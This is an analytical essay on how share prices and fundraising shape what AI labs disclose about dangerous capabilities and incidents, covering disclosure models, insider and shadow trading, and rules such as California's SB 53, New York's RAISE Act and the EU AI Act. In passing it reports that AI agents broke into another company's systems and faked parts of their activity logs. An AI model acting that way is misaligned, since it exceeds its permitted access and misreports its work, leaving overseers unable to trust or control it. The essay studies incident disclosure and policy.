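The 0.18 comes from the strongest fifth of labs, which are worth 0.9 on average (0.2 × 0.9). Labs worth between 0.43 and 0.8 disclose, while the weakest and the strongest stay silent. Investors can therefore no longer assume that silence is bad news, and the public hears about moderately dangerous capabilities but not the most dangerous ones.

This is the opposite of the earlier example, in which the lab gained by announcing a dangerous skill. Both are inferences from simple models, which differ in how severely governments respond. A strict rule that applies only to labs that disclose can stop labs from advertising danger, but it can also keep the government from learning about the worst dangers.

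### How the price reaches the people who decide

The market's reaction affects what a lab discloses only if the people who make that decision care about today's share price. Managers and shareholders who plan to keep their shares for ten years lose little from a temporary fall.

Share prices affect a lab's decision to disclose most directly through its managers' pay. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* starts from the argument that paying managers in shares does little to align their interests with those of owners if they receive the shares quickly. The study examines whether managers who must wait longer for their shares are more willing to forecast bad news.

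How much a manager gains from secrecy depends on how many shares they sell before the truth comes out, rather than how many they own. For example, a manager might hold shares worth $100 million and know a fact that will lower the price by 8% when it becomes public. If the manager sells a quarter of the shares first, secrecy saves them $2 million. If they sell none until the fact is public, secrecy saves them nothing. US law limits this motive by forbidding insiders to trade on material nonpublic information.

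Fundraising gives the whole company a similar motive. Suppose a lab needs to raise $50 billion by selling new shares. Investors value it at $1.5 trillion but would value it at $1.35 trillion if they knew about a failure of control.

| | Sells before disclosing | Discloses before selling |
|---|---|---|
| New investors' share of the lab | 3.23% | 3.57% |
| True value of their shares | $45.2 billion | $50 billion |
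| True value left for existing shareholders | $1,354.8 billion | $1,350 billion |

By waiting until after the sale, the lab gives its existing shareholders about $4.8 billion at the new investors' expense. Buyers in a public offering could sue under Section 11 to recover such a loss, but a lawsuit removes the gain only if the fact comes out and the buyers win.

A lab that pays for acquisitions with its own shares has a reason not to disclose news that would lower their price, since after a 10% fall it must hand over about 11% more shares for the same company. But concealment can also make lawsuits more expensive, because investors who bought the lab's shares can claim more if concealment inflated the price further.

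These pressures come at different times for private and listed labs. OpenAI's valuation matters most when it raises money, in rounds that are months apart, or when a shareholder such as SoftBank borrows against its stake. Anthropic's employees and investors can now see its share price change every trading day. Listing therefore makes the share price a constant concern, although it also brings legal duties to disclose. The trust that can elect most of Anthropic's directors protects managers from being voted out after the share price falls, but it does not make new shares easier to sell.

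### Early and late bad news

A lab that intends to disclose bad news can still choose when to do so. Its managers may delay in the hope that good news will arrive and offset the bad, or that they will have sold their shares or changed jobs before the disclosure.

*Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) looked for signs of delay in share prices. If managers let good news out as it arrives but save up bad news, a formal announcement of bad news should contain much more new information than one of good news. Suppose one company has good news worth 5% of its value, and another has bad news worth 5%. If leaks have already raised the first company's share price by 3%, its announcement adds only the remaining 2%. If none of the bad news has leaked, its announcement lowers the second company's price by the full 5%.

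Kothari and colleagues found this asymmetry and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. According to NYCU's *The Effect of News*, a short review of the study, they estimated the reactions as cumulative abnormal returns around dividend changes and managers' forecasts. The asymmetry shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that stops companies from giving important news to selected investors first. That fits the explanation, because the rule made it harder to leak good news. But the evidence is indirect, since investors who react more strongly to bad news would produce the same asymmetry without any delay.

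Research described by emlyon business school found that even the most competent managers often delay bad news. The researchers had expected this, partly because reporting bad news sooner can reduce executives' pay and partly because people generally prefer to give good news first.

Other evidence suggests that companies disclose bad news more readily than good news. *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) found that 25% of companies with very bad earnings news told investors early, compared with 6% of those with very good news, according to figures cited by Billings. Skinner attributed the difference to fear of lawsuits. Shareholders who buy at an inflated price can sue when it falls, but few people sue when good news raises the price.

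The two findings are compatible, because bad news can still come out late on average if only a quarter of companies with very bad news warn early. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters most when the news is so bad that managers expect to be sued anyway.

It is less clear that an early warning protects a company from lawsuits. In *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), Skinner found that early disclosures were more common in quarters that led to lawsuits. Managers have more reason to warn when the news is worse, and worse news also attracts more lawsuits, so this does not show that the warnings caused the lawsuits. Early disclosure may still make those lawsuits cheaper to settle. Billings describes the later evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that warnings do not trigger lawsuits and may deter certain kinds.

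If fear of lawsuits does encourage early disclosure, it should affect Anthropic more now that its shares are listed. OpenAI has fewer shareholders who could sue over a fall in price. But a lawsuit over a missed earnings forecast concerns a clear number, and it would be harder to prove when a lab should have disclosed an ambiguous test result.

### Waiting for someone else's news

Labs also have to consider what others are about to announce. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, presents a model in which managers' pay depends on the company's market value. As in Dye's model, investors do not know whether a manager has any news yet, but in this one public news about the industry will soon arrive.

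A company cannot take back an announcement, so it may gain by waiting. Suppose a lab has good test results that would raise its share price by 2% today. Next week a rival will publish results that are equally likely to raise or lower the lab's price by 5%. Investors will ignore the rival's results if the lab has published its own. If the rival's results raise the price, the lab stays silent and keeps the 5%. If they would lower it, the lab publishes and gets 2% instead. The average gain from waiting is 3.5%, so the lab gives up 2% for a week to get an average of 1.5 percentage points more afterwards.

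Bad public news has the opposite effect and can prompt several disclosures at once. In the earlier example with q at 0.5, a lab worth 0.3 hides its results because investors value a silent lab at 0.414. Now suppose that an accident elsewhere convinces investors that no lab is worth more than 0.5. They then value a silent lab at only 0.207, so the lab gains by proving that it is worth 0.3. Jung and Kwon had made a similar point about companies that disclose after investors learn bad news from another source.

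An accident at one AI lab could easily have this effect on others, since labs build similar agents and test them in similar ways. The model predicts a cluster of reports from labs with moderately bad records, while those with the worst records stay silent. Reports might also cluster because an accident prompts every lab to search its own records. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know when each lab discovered its incidents, not just when it published them.

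### Reasons to disclose despite the price

The basic models of disclosure consider only the current share price, and managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that the models could not explain how often companies forecast bad results.

Reputation is one influence the model omits. With q at 0.5, a lab worth 0.3 loses 0.114 by disclosing, because its price would be 0.414 if it stayed silent. If that disclosure convinced investors that the lab always reports what it knows, they would take its later silences as genuine ignorance and value the lab at 0.5. Its price would then be 0.086 higher each time it was silent, and two such gains would more than make up for the loss. In practice, one disclosure is unlikely to persuade investors completely, and a manager who expects to leave soon has little reason to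 care about the company's future reputation.

An incident is harder to keep secret when more employees know about it. If each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that it comes out is about 10% when ten people know and 87% when 200 do. At 87%, even a small extra penalty for concealment can make disclosure the cheaper choice. The Axios report of 24 November relied on more than two dozen sources, which suggests that the largest labs can't count on secrecy. A lab can respond by telling fewer people, but that also leaves fewer people to fix the problem.

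Regulators can use inspections and subpoenas to raise the chance of catching a lab that hides something. They can also discourage labs from being candid if they use a lab's own reports against it, as OpenAI could fear after California's lawsuit. Even a well-designed threat of punishment can make hiding more profitable for a lab that does not expect to be caught, because investors will treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong if they believe labs are too afraid of lawsuits to hide anything.

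A lab's mission may lead it to accept a lower share price. Anthropic's directors can lawfully do so to serve its public purpose, and some employees may care more about preventing a disaster than about the value of their shares. But the same purpose can be a reason for secrecy, as with the cryptographic algorithms that Anthropic and OpenAI left unnamed. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab is withholding a fact to protect the public or to protect its share price, unless someone who has seen the evidence can confirm the reason.

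## Rules that make disclosure depend less on the share price

A legal duty to report limits a lab's freedom to weigh each disclosure against its share price, because the lab must report even news that investors will dislike. But lawmakers must first define what a lab has to report, and the definition in force in California in 2026 left out the year's best-known incident.

### California's law and its first test

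California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and with each new model they must publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk and what they found. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

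Labs must also file confidential reports, which the public cannot obtain under the state's public records law. A large lab must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the lab must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

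A report that investors never see cannot lower the share price, so confidentiality removes one reason to stay silent. The law also does not count a loss in the value of equity as property damage, so if an AI agent attacked a listed company and the company's market value fell by $1 billion, that fall alone would not make the attack a catastrophe.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was the first major test of the law. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a state emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

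OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so the fourth kind might apply. The law exempts deception during tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking. The state may have read that exemption more broadly or thought that the catastrophic risk had not risen enough.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and later asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request may also have been in OpenAI's interest, because its incidents would look less unusual if competitors had to report theirs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

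Outsiders can check whether a lab has published a required document, but only the state can check whether it has filed a confidential report. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The legislator who chaired the August hearing said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

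From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. With so few large labs, the anonymity may not last. Suppose the report describes one serious incident that is equally likely to have happened at any of five labs, and that a confirmed incident would lower a lab's value by 5%. If the report becomes public, investors will mark down each lab by 1%. The four labs that had no incident can recover that loss by saying so, and investors will then identify the fifth lab by its silence.

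### New York, Europe and the size of the penalties

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the act gives labs 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when a lab has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the lab cannot gain time by investigating slowly.

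A shorter deadline helps only if the incident is reportable. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended act, covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and New York's deadline would probably not have changed that, because the breach injured nobody and the law requires a report to the state rather than to the victim.

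KPMG reports that Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026 and warns that the federal government may challenge or override such state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if the breach injures nobody, so it suits attacks like the one on Hugging Face better than the state laws do.

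The code also covers capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the code's requirement that developers define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. Developers report their assessments to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. The office can therefore learn about a dangerous capability before it harms anyone.

| | Incident report goes to | Usual deadline | Maximum penalty |
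|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The US penalties are tiny compared with what a lab's shareholders could lose from disclosure. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which OpenAI takes in about every ten minutes at its recent revenue of about $50 billion a year. If disclosing an incident would lower OpenAI's value by 1%, or about $8.5 billion at the March valuation, the loss would be more than 8,000 times that penalty. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, and a fine of 3% of OpenAI's annual revenue would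 be $1.5 billion. Even if OpenAI were certain to be caught, that fine would exceed the loss from disclosure only if disclosure lowered its value by less than about 0.2%.

The laws therefore rely heavily on labs' willingness to obey and on the chance that someone will expose violations. SB 53 raises that chance by forbidding labs to punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. It also requires large labs to give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The protection covers only employees whose job is to handle the risk of critical safety incidents, although others may have rights under general whistleblower law.

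Confidentiality does not protect a lab from prosecutors. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can pass incident reports to other agencies, and the law does not bar the use of a report against the lab that filed it. The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws, and the title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those on unfair competition and nuisance. A lab that fears such lawsuits still has a reason to interpret "critical safety incident" as narrowly as it can.

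### Outside auditors

SB 53 does not require outside audits. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required them annually, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that the federal government had obtained voluntary commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments implement an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

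Auditors could make silence harder to excuse, because investors would know that someone had examined the lab. But this depends on what the auditors are allowed to examine and whom they are allowed to tell. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the reviewers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A favourable audit with such limits would reveal little about whether managers had ignored warnings.

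### An incident report for investors

A different approach is to use securities law. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues proposed adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, based on the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents. Their examples of incidents include a model that misprices loans and a sudden loss of access to another company's model. A change in a model would qualify only if it meaningfully affected operations, customers, compliance or financial results.

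Another proposal would add a permanent section on AI to annual reports. Companies would explain how they test and monitor their AI systems, who is responsible for them, and which outside suppliers they depend on. Because the section would be due every year, companies could not wait for good news before publishing it.

Companies use Form 8-K mainly to announce good news about AI. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and used a language model to classify their tone. About two thirds were positive, and safety risks rarely appeared. Companies may be hiding bad news, or they may have had few AI accidents large enough to report.

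The main objection is that materiality measures harm to investors. The study of filings and incidents found that companies rarely warn of harms that fall mostly on the public. A model that could help someone build a weapon may not affect its developer's profits until somebody uses it to build one. A rule based on materiality also ties disclosure more closely to the share price, because a company must report news that could move the price.

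Strauss and colleagues reply, in effect, that regulators can enforce a standard based on material impacts. They call technical thresholds arbitrary and argue that courts and investors already understand effects on a company's operations, customers and earnings. They accept that no disclosure rules will fix every AI risk.

This is a good argument for adding the 8-K item, but not for relying on it alone. Courts have long experience with materiality, whereas SB 53's new definition did not cover the first major incident. But that experience doesn't help with a danger that never becomes material.

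An incident can also fall outside both kinds of rule. The Hugging Face attack did not meet California's threshold, and a listed lab might have decided that a similar attack would not matter to its investors because it cost so little to clean up. A state could close much of this gap by requiring labs to report every unauthorised entry by a model into someone else's system, whatever the cleanup costs.

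Form 8-K would not apply to OpenAI while it remains private. Under a 2012 law, a US company can have up to 2,000 shareholders of record before it must report like a listed one. A fund that pools many investors' money counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the investors behind such funds. They would also make a company register once it had privately raised a set amount, for example $1 billion, which OpenAI passed long ago.

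### Telling the government first

Some discoveries are too dangerous to publish immediately. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and co-authors proposed that labs and outside testers report dual-use capabilities, which people can use for both good and harm, to a central coordinator. The coordinator would alert the government agencies and companies best placed to prepare. The idea comes from software security, where researchers often tell a vendor about a flaw privately and wait for a patch before they publish.

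Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public. A private report has no immediate effect on the share price, so a lab has less reason to delay it. It also gives defenders time. But a useful warning has to reach many people, and any of them could trade on it before it becomes public. Project Glasswing gave more than 50 outside organisations access to Claude Mythos, and many of the partners had used it for weeks before the announcement.

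Telling the government does not release a listed lab from its duties to investors. If the lab sells new shares while keeping a material discovery secret, buyers may later sue. The lab may therefore have to choose between postponing the sale and revealing the discovery before defenders are ready.

### Who may trade on a secret

US law treats the people who learn such a secret differently, depending on their duties and on which shares they trade.

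| Who trades or receives the news | Shares | US law |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's employee | The lab's own | Classical insider trading: employees may not trade on their company's material secrets |
| A partner's engineer who promised secrecy | The lab's | Misappropriation: the engineer may not trade on a secret entrusted to them |
| A federal official | Any company's | The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that the ban on insider trading applies to officials |
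| A fund manager whom the lab tells first | The lab's | Selective disclosure: Regulation Fair Disclosure forbids a listed lab to do this unless the manager agrees to secrecy |
| A lab's employee | A security company's | Shadow trading: the SEC treats it as illegal, but an appeal is pending |

Regulation Fair Disclosure covers what a company tells investors and market professionals, so a listed lab may still warn a government or a company that has to repair a flaw. Some companies that receive these warnings also trade shares. JPMorganChase, a launch partner in Project Glasswing, does so on a large scale and has to keep its traders from learning what its security staff know.

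Shadow trading means using one company's secret to trade another company's shares. It is the kind of insider trading most relevant to AI disclosures, because the largest measured price moves have mostly been at companies other than the lab. For example, OpenAI's employees can trade CrowdStrike's shares on an exchange even though they can't trade OpenAI's there.

*Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (Wilson, MacKay and colleagues, 2026) describes the only shadow trading case to reach a jury. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, who worked at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer would probably buy Medivation. Seven minutes later he bought options on shares in Incyte, another drug company. Incyte rose 7.7% when the takeover became public, and Panuwat made about $107,000. A jury found him liable in 2024, and the court imposed a penalty of three times his profit. He appealed,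 and the appeals court had not ruled by August 2026.

A penalty of that size may not deter a trader who expects to escape detection. Even if the trader also had to repay the profit, the trade would be profitable on average whenever the chance of being caught was below one in four. This calculation leaves out legal costs, a ruined career and possible imprisonment.

Critics object that people cannot obey the rule if they do not know which companies the SEC will consider linked. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 30 takeovers. They used a language model to score how similar other companies were to the one being bought, based on their annual reports. The scores had a correlation of 0.07 with those companies' abnormal returns, which was not statistically significant, so similar reports did not predict which shares would react.

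The study weakens the idea that public filings reveal the links, but an insider often knows much more than the filings contain. An OpenAI employee who knew in July that the agents had exploited JFrog's software would not have needed an annual report to see the link. Cybersecurity companies as a group were obviously linked, but it was not obvious whether their shares would rise or fall. They fell after the Mythos leak in March and rose after the cryptography warnings in December. An insider could still have profited from options that pay out after a large move in either direction.

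### Dates, trading bans and proof

The lab's own rules can remove some of this doubt. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in five public companies now explicitly bans shadow trading. A lab could require everyone who knows of an unpublished danger to hold only broad index funds until it publishes. Banning only specific shares would be less burdensome, but few people would have thought to include JFrog before July. The index-fund rule is reasonable for a few weeks but difficult to follow for months, especially for partners' employees who receive part of their pay in shares.

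Requiring every lab to publish its test results and incidents on a set day each quarter would prevent it from waiting for a calm market or a competitor's bad news. A lab with nothing to report would have to say so. Researchers studying the price reaction would also know the date in advance. But an incident would wait about 45 days on average, so urgent cases would still need a separate deadline. It would be better to give each lab a different date, because researchers could not separate one lab's effect on prices from another's if all labs published on the same day.

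Publishing outside trading hours gives investors time to read before they trade. Anthropic announced Claude Code Security at 1:00 p.m. on a Friday, and security shares began to fall within minutes. An evening announcement in New York would still reach the Tokyo market, where SoftBank trades, before New York reopened, and Bitcoin trades at all hours. Publishing on a weekend works better for shares, but it may not prevent a large move. Chip shares fell sharply on the Monday after Amodei's September essay, even though investors had been able to read it since Saturday.

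When a lab cannot safely prove a claim in public, independent reviewers can examine the evidence and report whether the danger is real and how urgent it is, without publishing the method. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers calculated how far the attack was from being practical, which was more useful to investors than a general assurance. Reviewers should state who paid them and what they could not examine, so readers can judge how much to trust the confirmation.

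Even a confirmed warning leaves people guessing if it doesn't name the affected product. Naming the safe products would help their owners, but it can also help attackers. If ten encryption methods might be vulnerable and a lab says nine are safe, it has identified the tenth.

If the flaw can be fixed, the lab can tell the supplier first and name the software publicly when the patch is released. This would probably also reduce the loss to the supplier's shareholders, since older research on software flaws found smaller losses when a patch was ready. But the name has to stay secret until then. OpenAI did not name JFrog's software on 21 July, but an analyst had guessed it by the next day.

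The cybersecurity rule for Form 8-K lets the US attorney general delay a filing that would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and a Form 8-K item for AI could allow the same delay. SB 53 lets labs remove sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must explain the removal as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Investigators can then check whether a lab removed details to protect the public from attackers or to avoid embarrassment.
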